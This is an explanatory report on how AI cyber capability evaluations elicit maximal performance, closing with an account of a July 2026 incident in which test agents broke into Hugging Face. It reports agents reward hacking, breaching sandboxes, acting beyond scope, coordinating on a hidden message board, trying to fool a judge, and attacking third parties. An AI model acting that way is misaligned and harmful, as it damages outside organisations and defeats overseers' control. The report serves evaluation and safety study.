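# Maximal capability elicitation and safe agent conduct in AI cyber evaluations

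## What does a cyber capability evaluation measure, and what counts as leaving its bounds?

A cyber capability evaluation tests how well an AI model can break into computer systems. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) run their own. Developers use the results to help decide how to release the model and which protections to put around it. The tests have had to become harder quickly. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded at 73% of the institute's expert-level exercises in April 2026, while the best models two years earlier could barely finish beginners' exercises.

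Evaluators usually test an agent, which is a model that issues commands and reads the results in a loop until it stops or its budget runs out. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that agents under test had acted against real organisations. Whether an agent broke the rules in such a case depends on what the evaluators asked it to do, what they allowed, and how they had isolated the test environment.

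### From the prompt to the score

*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent test into inputs, an execution loop and outputs. The inputs are the task instructions, any standing instructions to the model, and the settings of the scaffold (some sources say harness), which is the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions.

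*Cybench* (2024), a set of 40 hacking exercises, is a simple example. Each task has a text description, starter files and an evaluator, a small program that checks the answer. The agent types commands into a container, a sealed-off software environment, running Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security tools. The machine it has to attack runs in a separate container on the same private network. After each command, the scaffold returns the output or error message, and the model chooses the next command. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. It ends when the agent submits an answer, gives up, or reaches a limit on steps, time, money or tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes).

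An agent succeeds by submitting a flag, a hidden string that it should be able to read only after breaking in. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) ran a Cybench variant that gave the agent three tools (a command line, Python, and one for submitting answers) and three tries per challenge. The scorer gave one point if the submitted text contained the correct flag, regardless of capitalization, and zero otherwise. It did not check how the agent got the flag.

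All of this runs inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to confine the agent. Sandboxes vary a good deal in how strictly they isolate the agent. OpenAI gave its agents a command line, a browser and a way to install software, and controlled the network separately from the container. In most of its cyber tests, Anthropic provides no internet connection and tells the model so. AISI deliberately allowed internet access in the test that went wrong in July 2026.

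### Exercises, ranges and exploit benchmarks

Cybench consists of capture-the-flag tasks, a format that human hackers use for training and competition. Each task isolates a skill, such as breaking a cipher or taking a program apart to see how it works. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute moved beyond adapting public tasks of this kind because they were too simple and unrealistic and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

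A cyber range is a simulated network built for attack exercises, where an agent must chain many steps across several machines. AISI's range "The Last Ones" imitates an attack on a corporate network in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. The steps are grouped into nine milestones, and an agent earns credit for partial progress, with a budget of up to 100 million tokens per run (*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, 2026). In April 2026 Mythos Preview completed the whole chain in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI later reported 6 of 10 for a newer version of the same model. The range had no active defenders, and agents were not penalized for setting off alarms. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how well an agent could attack a well-defended company, and the scoring did nothing to discourage reckless methods.

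Exploit-writing benchmarks test one step in depth. The agent must turn a known flaw in real software into a working attack, called an exploit. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 such tasks, drawn from ordinary application software, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, and the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw, an input that triggers it, and a live target that it can attack repeatedly and reset.

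ExploitGym also has a stricter scorer. The agent must capture the flag, and a second AI agent, the judge, then reads the record of the run to check whether the attack used the flaw named in the task. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, of which 157 counted as successes, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 captured 210, of which 120 counted. In most of the runs that captured a flag but did not count, the agent had found and used a different flaw in the same software.

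### Capability and propensity

*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) gives the usual definitions of capability and propensity. A model has a capability if it would normally succeed at something if it tried. Its propensities are what it tends to do in a given setting. For example, a model may know how to break into a hospital's network but never do it.

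The phrase "were it to try" matters when interpreting a score. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (showing it). A genuine success is good evidence of competence, but a failure is much weaker evidence of its absence, because the model may have refused, run out of budget or given up. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 solved 7 ExploitGym tasks while the older Opus 4.6 solved 15, and Wang and colleagues found that the newer model often stopped early after judging the flaw unusable. Elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance, exists largely to close the gap between performance and competence.

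So a tendency, in this case a readiness to give up, can lower a score meant to measure ability. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) found more generally that differences in propensity produced predictable differences in task performance between systems of similar ability. In the standard model of test scores, the chance of success rises along an S-shaped curve as ability exceeds difficulty, so more ability never lowers that chance. For propensities, *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) instead gives each test item a lower and an upper bound, because a model can have too much of a trait as well as too little. A test scored only by whether the model finds the flag in effect sets a lower bound on persistence but no upper bound.

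A capability test can also provide evidence of propensity. An agent chooses between routes over hundreds or thousands of steps, and the logs record those choices even though the score leaves them out. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a model's answers about a hypothetical situation poorly predict what an agent with real tools will do in it. By that standard, the log of a hacking test is rather good evidence, since the agent had tools and used them. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI searched such logs and found that every model it checked tried to cheat some of the time, with no clear relation between how often a model tried and how capable it was.

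The evidence has two limits, though. First, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines the propensity that matters to a deployer as the one an agent has under deployment conditions, and a hacking test is an unusual setting because the evaluator has told the agent to attack something and has usually switched off some protections. Second, an agent that stayed in bounds because it could not find the way out has not shown restraint. *PropensityBench* (2025), a test designed for propensity, removes the second problem by giving models simulated dangerous tools that anyone could operate, so that only the choice to use them varies.

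### One task, four outcomes

Suppose an evaluator invents a shipping firm, Northmoor Freight, and builds it a small network with a booking website and a records server that holds the flag. The rules permit attacks only on those two machines. The agent works in a container that can also reach a software library for installing tools. A scoring program runs elsewhere.

In an intended solution, the agent finds the flaw that the designers left in the booking site, moves from there to the records server, reads the flag and submits it.

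*Reward hacking inside the test.* Suppose someone has left a copy of the flag in a set-up file in the agent's own container, and the agent finds it and submits it. The agent has earned the point by a route the designers did not intend and without demonstrating any hacking, but it has stayed on the machines it was given. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in 2025, found real cases in the centre's logs. In at least 4.8% of runs on one internal benchmark, agents passed by crashing the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw.

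An agent can leave its bounds by acting against a system outside its scope, the set of systems and methods it is authorised to use. For example, an agent that gets stuck might try the name "Northmoor Freight" on an internet connection that the evaluator forgot to close, and attack a real company of that name without breaking through any barrier. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes such a case, and AISI's *Incident Report* stresses that its agents also reached outsiders without escaping from anything.

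In a *sandbox breach*, the agent defeats the isolation itself, for instance by taking control of the computer that runs its container, and may do nothing further. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox weakness to read files outside its environment. Anthropic rated this as low in severity.

The last three overlap, and one act can belong to all of them.

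| What the agent does | Reward hacking | Outside the scope | Sandbox breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploits the booking site and reads the flag | no | no | no |
| Submits a copy of the flag left in its own container | yes | no | no |
| Attacks the real firm over an open connection and finds no flag | no | yes | no |
| Takes control of the host computer, then stops | no | yes | yes |
| Takes control of the host computer and copies the flag from the scoring program | yes | yes | yes |

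OpenAI's July 2026 incident resembles the bottom row. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that agents that had escaped their sandboxes attacked the company Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer, so one operation left the sandbox, went out of scope and served an attempt at reward hacking.

The technique an agent uses does not by itself show which outcome has occurred. In ExploitGym's Linux kernel tasks, the flag lies outside a sandbox on the target machine, and the agent's assignment is to break out of that sandbox. Using the same skill against the sandbox around its own workspace is a breach. Reward hacking is also not always a sign of weakness or bad conduct. An agent that captures an ExploitGym flag through a flaw it discovered itself has taken an unintended route and fails the judge's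 check, but it harms nobody, and Wang and colleagues call this an important sign of capability.

Institutions define cheating differently, which makes their figures hard to compare. Hamin and Edelman define it as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how its designers built it, which spoils the measurement. AISI defines it as taking any shortcut that is out of scope or against the rules. An agent that attacks the real Northmoor by mistake has not spoiled a measurement and was probably not looking for a shortcut, so a count of cheating under either definition could miss the most harmful act in the table.

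Written rules also leave gaps. In the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed, its prompt did not limit where the agents could look for the flag. The companies they broke into were still out of scope on any sensible reading, because an evaluator cannot authorise an attack on somebody else's servers.

### Three configurations of one model

A model's name does not identify what an evaluator tested. The same trained model can appear in at least three configurations.

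A public product's score on a cyber evaluation largely reflects its filters. One such filter is a cyber classifier, which is separate from the model and blocks hacking-related requests or outputs. When Wang and colleagues left OpenAI's default filters on, the filters stopped GPT-5.5 before its first command in 88.2% of attempts, and no run got as far as a working attack. Anthropic's public Fable 5 redirects hacking-related requests to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that, as a result, the public Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests.

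Evaluators who want to test the model itself switch off the classifiers but keep the model's safety training. That training still affects the model's behavior. GPT-5.4 declined to continue with 36 ExploitGym tasks even with OpenAI's filters disabled. The agents in Anthropic's three incidents and in AISI's ran in this configuration. Of the two models in OpenAI's case, GPT-5.6 Sol was a released model running without its product safeguards, and the other was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

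Developers make a "helpful-only" model by leaving out the training that teaches it to refuse. Anthropic uses these models in some of its own tests and gives outside evaluators models with harmlessness training, models without it, or both.

The published documents do not always distinguish these clearly. Anthropic's system card describes both the helpful-only version and Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards, but it also reports that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. There are also intermediate cases. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that one tier of OpenAI's programme for vetted security professionals offers GPT-5.6 Sol with the system-level filters removed, and a higher tier offers GPT-5.6-Cyber. Removing the filters does not change GPT-5.6 Sol itself, but OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber further for security work. It completed 95% of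 the sensitive requests in an internal benchmark, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026).

The implications of an incident depend on the configuration tested. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, so Anthropic expects their alignment to be similar, and a bad tendency in Mythos 5 is probably also present in Fable 5. Fable 5 customers might not see it, though, because the classifiers may intervene first. Bad conduct by a helpful-only model wouldn't be good evidence of a released model's tendencies or of what its customers would see, because the developer left out training that might have prevented the conduct.

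### The conflict

A hacking test rewards an agent for finding a way in that nobody expected. Anthropic wrote that the agents in its own incidents did what capture-the-flag exercises train human experts to do, and OpenAI accepts that it often wants an intelligent agent to find hidden shortcuts. To act safely, the same agent must recognize and avoid routes that go through a stranger's server or the scoring program, or that break out of the sandbox. A simple scorer gives the same credit for the flag whichever route the agent took. An evaluator who rules out every unexpected route will underestimate the model, but allowing all of them means relying on the sandbox and the model's own training to keep the exercise within bounds.

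## Why and how do evaluators bring out a model's full ability?

A failed hacking test is only weak evidence that a model lacks the ability. Evaluators therefore worry about under-elicitation, in which a test's set-up keeps the model from showing its full ability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, treats even thorough elicitation as a lower bound on what may emerge in real use, because people keep finding better scaffolds and techniques after the test.

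Attackers have good reason to look for ability that a test missed. A criminal group can rewrite a failed prompt, improve its scaffold and try again, all for little money. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. For a run of 100 million tokens, The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* cites AISI's figures of about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters.

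Developers also base release decisions on the results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) describes the usual process at the large AI companies that belong to the forum. A developer sets capability thresholds in advance, tests whether a model has reached them, and adds safeguards if it has. In OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" cyber threshold if, for example, it can automate whole attacks against reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI must then have strong safeguards against misuse before releasing it. A "Critical" model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened real-world systems without human help. OpenAI commits to halting further development of such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) reports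 that, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments, the company could not rule out Critical capability in its upcoming model Astra.

Under-elicitation can put a model on the wrong side of such a line. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. If a developer overestimates a model, it restricts a useful product needlessly but can lift the restriction later. Underestimating the model may give attackers a tool, which the developer cannot take back if it has published the weights.

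### What the rules require

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, contains the most detailed version of the duty. Appendix 3.2 commits signatories to elicitation that is at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as going beyond best practice. They must minimize the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that a model deceives its testers, for instance by underperforming on purpose (sandbagging). At a minimum, evaluators must match both the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model and the scaffolding and tools of its expected use.

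Under Appendix 3.4 of the Code, evaluation teams get access to the version of the model with the fewest safety mitigations, such as a helpful-only version if one exists. They also get enough computing power for long runs, parallel runs and re-runs, and engineers to find software bugs and refusals that lower the scores. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. It therefore asks for most of the practices that evaluators used in the summer of 2026, but Appendix 3 does not mention open internet access.

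The Code is optional. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a provider may show in other ways that it complies with the EU's AI Act, and that the Commission's enforcement powers began only on August 2, 2026. The institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares companies' published practice with Appendix 3.2 and lists flexible token limits in cyber evaluations among the methods already in use.

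Among the companies' policies, OpenAI's is the most specific. Its evaluations should approximate the full capability that the adversary in its threat model could extract. Testers should use the highest-capability settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best scaffolds available. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples), since an attacker could do the same. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that this framework remained the foundation of its approach.

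Anthropic has instead made its elicitation requirements less specific. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* set aside 1% of computing power for elicitation, and the October 2024 version replaced that with a general requirement to match the efforts expected of adversaries. Version 3.4 (2026), in force from July 8, has no itemized elicitation rule and no cyber threshold. It commits Anthropic to "significant effort" in investigating the case that a model is risky, and gives capability evaluations as an example. Anthropic now covers cyber offense in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, published to meet California's AI transparency law.

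METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compared 12 company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found a commitment to full elicitation in seven, including version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The policies of xAI and NVIDIA were among the five without one. METR set a low bar, counting any stated intention to test in a way that does not underestimate the model.

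A written commitment to thorough elicitation also doesn't guarantee that a developer will carry it out. In October 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step, and best-of-N, which takes the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low, but it began tracking such gaps systematically.

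### Filters and refusals

Switching off the cyber classifiers makes the largest difference of any practice here, at least for OpenAI's models. On ExploitGym, GPT-5.5 went from no working attacks with the classifiers on to 120 counted successes with them off. The classifiers had kept the model from using an ability it already had.

OpenAI runs ExploitGym without its production classifiers to estimate a model's maximal cyber capability and design safeguards to fit. A test with the classifiers on would show that the product is safe while they work, but not what could happen if someone bypassed them or stole the model. OpenAI therefore could not use such a test to determine how strong the classifiers need to be. As a trusted testing partner, AISI can disable developers' classifiers. It did so in its July 2026 test and describes this as common practice in frontier evaluations.

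Models can still refuse tasks once the filters are off, but the published gain from removing refusals is smaller than the gain from removing filters. GPT-5.4 declined to finish 36 ExploitGym tasks, 4% of the total, so a version that never refused could have scored at most 4 percentage points higher. This figure covers one model on tasks that look like ordinary security research. Tasks that look more like crimes might produce many more refusals.

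Developers can reduce refusals by building a helpful-only model or by fine-tuning afterwards. Fine-tuning may also recover abilities that a model conceals. In 2024 Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues trained "password-locked" models to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to bring the ability back. The concealment was artificial, so the result doesn't establish how well fine-tuning would work on a current model that had learned to underperform on its own.

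### Prompts, scaffolds and internet access

The evidence of gains is thinner for the other changes to the set-up, although evaluators use all of them.

Prompts that urge the agent to keep trying are meant for models that give up early. Claude Opus 4.7 is an obvious candidate because it often stopped early on ExploitGym. Encouragement might have closed part of its gap to the older Opus 4.6, but the whole gap is 8 tasks out of 898, or less than one percentage point. Work on 3CB, a 2024 set of hacking exercises, had already noted how sensitive such scores are to the prompt. AISI's larger studies varied the token budget but not the wording, so they don't measure how much encouragement adds. Encouragement may also affect how an agent behaves when it is stuck, which is separate from how much it can do.

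A better scaffold can help a model use the ability it already has. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long attack produces far more than that. If an agent loses track of what it tried earlier, a large token budget is of little use. For runs of up to 50 million tokens, AISI gave its agents a compaction tool that let them keep track of more of their history within the same window. The security company Irregular used a similar method in its own tests.

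AISI says it cannot separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. Different models gained different amounts from extra budget under the same type of scaffold, which suggests that much of the effect depends on the model. But that comparison cannot show whether an untested scaffold would work better. When AISI tracks progress over time, it uses a deliberately simple scaffold and accepts that this lowers success rates. The Decoder reports that AISI also warns its tests may slightly underestimate open-weight models, because it did not tune the set-up for them. Differences between models' results therefore partly reflect how well the scaffold suits each model.

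Internet access is the least well supported of these practices, given how much trouble it caused. AISI allowed it because a capable human attacker would have it and because the agents needed to download tools. Both reasons are sensible, but AISI didn't attribute any score gain to either. Downloading tools doesn't require open access, since OpenAI supplied its agents with software through an internal copy of the public package libraries (though agents broke through that too). The comparison with human attackers is the stronger reason, because real attackers do look things up. Still, the task was to attack a simulated network, and it is hard to see what an agent could legitimately find online that would help, apart from tools and general knowledge.

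### Larger token budgets

Evaluators have much better data on token budgets. Until late 2025, many models stopped making progress early in a run, so a modest limit saved money without changing the result much. AISI and Irregular then tested both older and newer models with far larger budgets, up to 50 million tokens in AISI's tests and 1,000 turns in Irregular's. Recent models productively used budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical settings allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

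AISI found that success rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds 3 points, going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, a little over four doublings, adds about 13 points. Gaining another 3 points would take an additional 50 million tokens per run.

The curve keeps rising because each increase in the token budget brings more long tasks within reach. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compared the fewest tokens any agent had needed for a task with the time a skilled human would take, and found that the two rise together across 78 of AISI's own hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those probably matter most for a dangerous attack. The relationship is noisy, and AISI has checked it only for hacking and software. Extra tokens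 seem to help most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running an exploit to see if it succeeds. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget.

The token budget also affects how fast models appear to improve. AISI estimates the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes successfully 80% of the time. For the best current models, the estimate rises from roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the fitted trend is about 60% steeper at the larger budget because newer models gain more from extra tokens.

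I would not lean hard on the 14 hours.

 

The longest task in the suite used in AISI's earlier post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, took 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even when limited to 2.5 million tokens. An estimate of 14 hours therefore probably reflects the fitted curve more than observed failures on long tasks. It is still clear enough that the same models do better with more tokens.

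In cyber ranges, models can get further through a single long attack when they have more tokens. No model that AISI tested completed "The Last Ones", its simulated attack on a corporate network, with fewer than 30 million tokens. Opus 4.6 had completed an average of 9.8 steps after 10 million tokens and 16 after 100 million. If AISI had stopped every run at 10 million tokens, it would have recorded no complete attacks, even by Mythos Preview.

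These are the published results with a limit of 100 million tokens per run:

| Model | Tester | Average progress, out of 32 steps | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | AISI | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | AISI | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | AISI | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | AISI | – | 3 of 10 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | CAISI | 11 | – |
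| Kimi K3 | CAISI | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Most cyber-capable US models | CAISI | 28.5 | – |

Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, and AISI expects that it would have got further with a larger budget. The Decoder reports that two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Mythos 5, nearly complete the range, which is consistent with CAISI's average of 28.5 steps for the leading US models. The newer version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

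Ten runs is a small sample, however. The exact 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% for three successes in ten, and 26% to 88% for six. These intervals overlap substantially, so the increase from three to six is weak evidence of improvement by itself, though the first solution of "Cooling Tower" strengthens the case.

To decide how large a budget should be, Irregular proposes looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. This figure is very high with a tiny budget because hardly any runs succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. The budget at the lowest point is a reasonable guide to what an economical attacker would spend, but a poor guide to the limit of a model's ability, because an attacker who wants one particular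 target may spend more than the efficient amount. To assess that limit, AISI checks whether the range of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing as the budget rises.

### Repeated attempts

An evaluator can also spend tokens on more attempts instead of longer ones. If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

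1 − (1 − p)^k.

The first version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If p is 0.3, the chance of at least one complete attack is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%, over five attempts and 97% over ten. For Kimi K3, which succeeded in 1 of 10, the chance is 41% over five attempts and 65% over ten. At $85 per attempt, the figure for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, five attempts would cost $425. An attacker who can afford repeated attempts may therefore succeed quite dependably even when most attempts fail.

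However, uncertainty about p makes the formula's result uncertain too. If p could be anywhere between 7% and 65%, the chance of success in five attempts ranges from about 29% to more than 99%.

The formula also applies to only one task at a time. Suppose a benchmark has two tasks, one that the agent never solves and one that it solves 60% of the time. The average success rate is 30%, for which the formula gives 83% over five attempts. The correct figure is about 49%, because the agent will almost certainly solve the second task and will never solve the first. Applying the formula to a benchmark's average score will therefore overstate how much repeated attempts help.

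Attempts are also not always independent. In AISI's July 2026 test, one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. A real defender might notice the first attempt and fix the flaw before the second, which would make repetition less useful than the formula implies.

An evaluator who wants to find the limit of a model's ability needs to vary both the number of attempts and their length. A budget of 100 million tokens allows one run of that length or ten runs of 10 million. If an agent fails a short task only because it is erratic, ten runs give it ten chances to succeed, but on "The Last Ones" they would all have ended too early.

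### The objection that nobody deploys a model this way

Critics can fairly object that no real product uses maximal settings, and the evaluators agree on this point. AISI wrote that the conditions of its July test do not reflect how developers offer frontier models to the public, and OpenAI wrote the same of its production environments. The public cannot give GPT-5.6 Sol an attack task with every filter off. Customers and companies can therefore learn little about the risk they face today from a headline that a model can take over a corporate network.

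Evaluators want to know what a determined attacker could obtain, and such a person would not settle for the default product. Attackers may get past a filter or steal a model, and they can wait for an equivalent model without filters. The wait is fairly short. On "The Last Ones", AISI found that GLM-5.2 gets as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. A maximal test of a closed model is therefore also a forecast of what anyone will soon be able to download.

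This reply is right about the purpose of the test, but it can be overstated. Maximal elicitation gives an upper bound on the danger only if evaluators work at least as hard as attackers. They probably don't, which makes the model look weaker than it is. The Code's glossary describes a capable non-state threat as roughly ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on an operation. A tenth of that money would buy more than a thousand runs at $85 each, but AISI gave Mythos Preview only ten. There is also an error in the opposite direction, because the ranges have no active defenders and a complete attack there overstates what the same agent would achieve against a well-defended company. Nobody has shown that the two errors cancel out.

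A better answer to the objection is to test the model both with and without its safeguards and keep the results separate. The Code already supports this approach. It requires signatories to match the likely misuser and the expected use in their evaluations, and Appendix 3.3 separately requires tests of how well safeguards withstand attack. Together, the results show how much harm the safeguards have to prevent and whether they can prevent it.

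Maximal settings are still risky because they combine a model that has few restraints with a difficult goal, powerful tools and a great deal of time. Appendix 3.4 covers part of the problem by telling signatories to consider the security risks of giving evaluators heightened access and to take appropriate measures. Appendix 4 calls for sandboxes to stop a model from copying itself out. Neither appendix sets a rule for which outside systems an agent may reach during testing.

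## What happened in OpenAI's evaluation of July 2026?

Within a week, about 700 of the agents in OpenAI's July 2026 cyber tests had taken part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where companies and researchers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not intended the agents to reach any outside system. They were working on a benchmark called ExploitGym, under settings that were looser in several ways than those its designers had used.

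### What ExploitGym asks

Wang and colleagues built the benchmark from real flaws that the software's maintainers had already fixed. It has 520 tasks in ordinary application software, 185 in Chrome's JavaScript engine and 193 in the Linux kernel. The agent receives an input that may do no more than crash the program, and has to build on it until the agent can run code with privileges it should not have.

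The agent may use only the flaw specified in the task. Older software often contains several flaws, some easier to exploit than the specified one, so without this rule two agents with the same task could be solving different problems. The rule also makes the results useful to defenders who want to know how serious a particular flaw is.

To check how reliably AI judges could enforce the rule, Wang and colleagues compared two judges with human experts on 58 runs. One judge agreed with the experts on all 58 runs, and the other on 56. Except in the tests that Anthropic ran, both judges then scored every captured flag, and people settled the disagreements.

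But the designers do not have a working exploit for every task, and they acknowledge that some of the named flaws may be impossible to exploit. A working judge will fail every attempt at an impossible task, so an agent could pass one only by deceiving the judge.

### How OpenAI ran it

Besides switching off the cyber classifiers, OpenAI left out the system prompts (standing instructions) that its products use to keep a model within bounds, and the automatic reviewer that checks risky actions before they happen. The other settings also differed from the published tests:

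| Setting | Wang and colleagues' tests | OpenAI's July runs |
|---|---|---|
| Time | two hours per task, or six in one comparison | varying budgets, with many runs lasting several days |
| Scale | one attempt per model at each task | tens of thousands of agents in parallel |
| Network | a filter that allowed only approved sources of software | no direct internet, but a shared package server |
| Scoring | the flag, then a judge | the flag only |

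OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the outside world, but the package server they all used was the weak point. The server ran JFrog's Artifactory, which fetched and stored public software so that agents could install what they needed without going online themselves. It could therefore contact the internet on an agent's behalf. It also did not keep agents apart, so they could see which packages others were requesting.

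The missing judge also mattered. OpenAI told each agent to use only the named flaw and warned that any other approach would fail, but the agents did not know that nothing checked which approach they used. Wijk and colleagues concluded that an agent could have earned a perfect score by submitting the right flag, however it had obtained it.

The two models that took part in the attack on Hugging Face were GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal OpenAI research model of about the same size. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and only a small number of staff used it. According to Wijk and colleagues, it was not a helpful-only model, and OpenAI had not built it to demonstrate bad behavior. A lack of refusal training therefore does not explain what it did.

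### Warnings in May and June

Agents had been misusing the package server for two months before the attack. On May 8, during a training run, an agent that could not reach files it needed for its task tried to get online through the server and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on the server asking others to upload a file it was missing. More agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes became a message board.

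By May 26, agents were reaching the internet through the server. Around that time, an internal OpenAI team noticed some of the message board activity and the forbidden internet access. Also on May 26, agents in a different research workload used exposed credentials to create material on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence connecting that episode to the July break-in, but it shows that agents had acted on Hugging Face without permission six weeks before the break-in.

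The most serious warning came on June 26, when agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the package server. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and the staff who investigated traced the activity to ExploitGym. They recognized that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the wider network, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. The agents kept control until their own heavy traffic took the server down late on July 4.

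OpenAI then took the server offline and started a fresh one, which erased the message board. OpenAI also removed the login that agents had shared, blocked the route they had used to gain administrator control, and restricted the requests they could make. Cyber evaluations resumed on July 7.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the message board existed, or how significant it was, when they approved these repairs. Their responders had identified it nine days earlier. OpenAI treated the episode mainly as a security flaw in one product and fixed that flaw, but it continued to give agents a shared server, and they soon found another way to misuse it. The company concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

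### From the message board to Hugging Face

The earliest runs that Wijk and colleagues examined began at about 21:00 UTC on July 7. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent reached an outside website through the new server about three hours later.

On July 8 agents began leaving messages on the server again. At about 23:00 one agent started what became the main board, asking for ideas about a task it had concluded was impossible. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there.

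That same night the agents worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they could produce the flag for any task. OpenAI was not running the judge described in the ExploitGym paper, and under the scoring it used, the agents could have submitted their flags and finished. But they had read the paper and expected the judge to disqualify a flag obtained this way. Much of what they did over the next four days was an attempt to fool that judge.

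The agents organized themselves to a surprising degree. They took names, claimed jobs, and developed conventions for pausing or vetoing each other's plans. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. One agent with a large budget acted as a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Other agents, often with little budget left, risked ruining their own tasks to run experiments the rest could learn from. Wijk and colleagues think the group did things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even in a very long run. Still, by July 13 the group had not found a general way to pass off illegitimate flags as legitimate.

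This work led to the attack on Hugging Face. On July 9 agents took over a test environment another organization was running on Modal, a cloud computing provider, and used it as a more convenient base for reaching the internet. On July 10 an agent found Hugging Face users' working credentials exposed online and shared them on the board.

Early on July 11 an agent got one of Hugging Face's servers to disclose internal data, and by about 16:00 UTC agents were running their own commands there. Within 13 hours of the first such command, they had administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face's machines. By OpenAI's count, its agents ran code on 41 production workers, the processes that handle datasets for the platform. The agents also downloaded four private code repositories and some private benchmark data. One agent changed a private repository and proposed that Hugging Face adopt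 the change, but nobody merged it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform.

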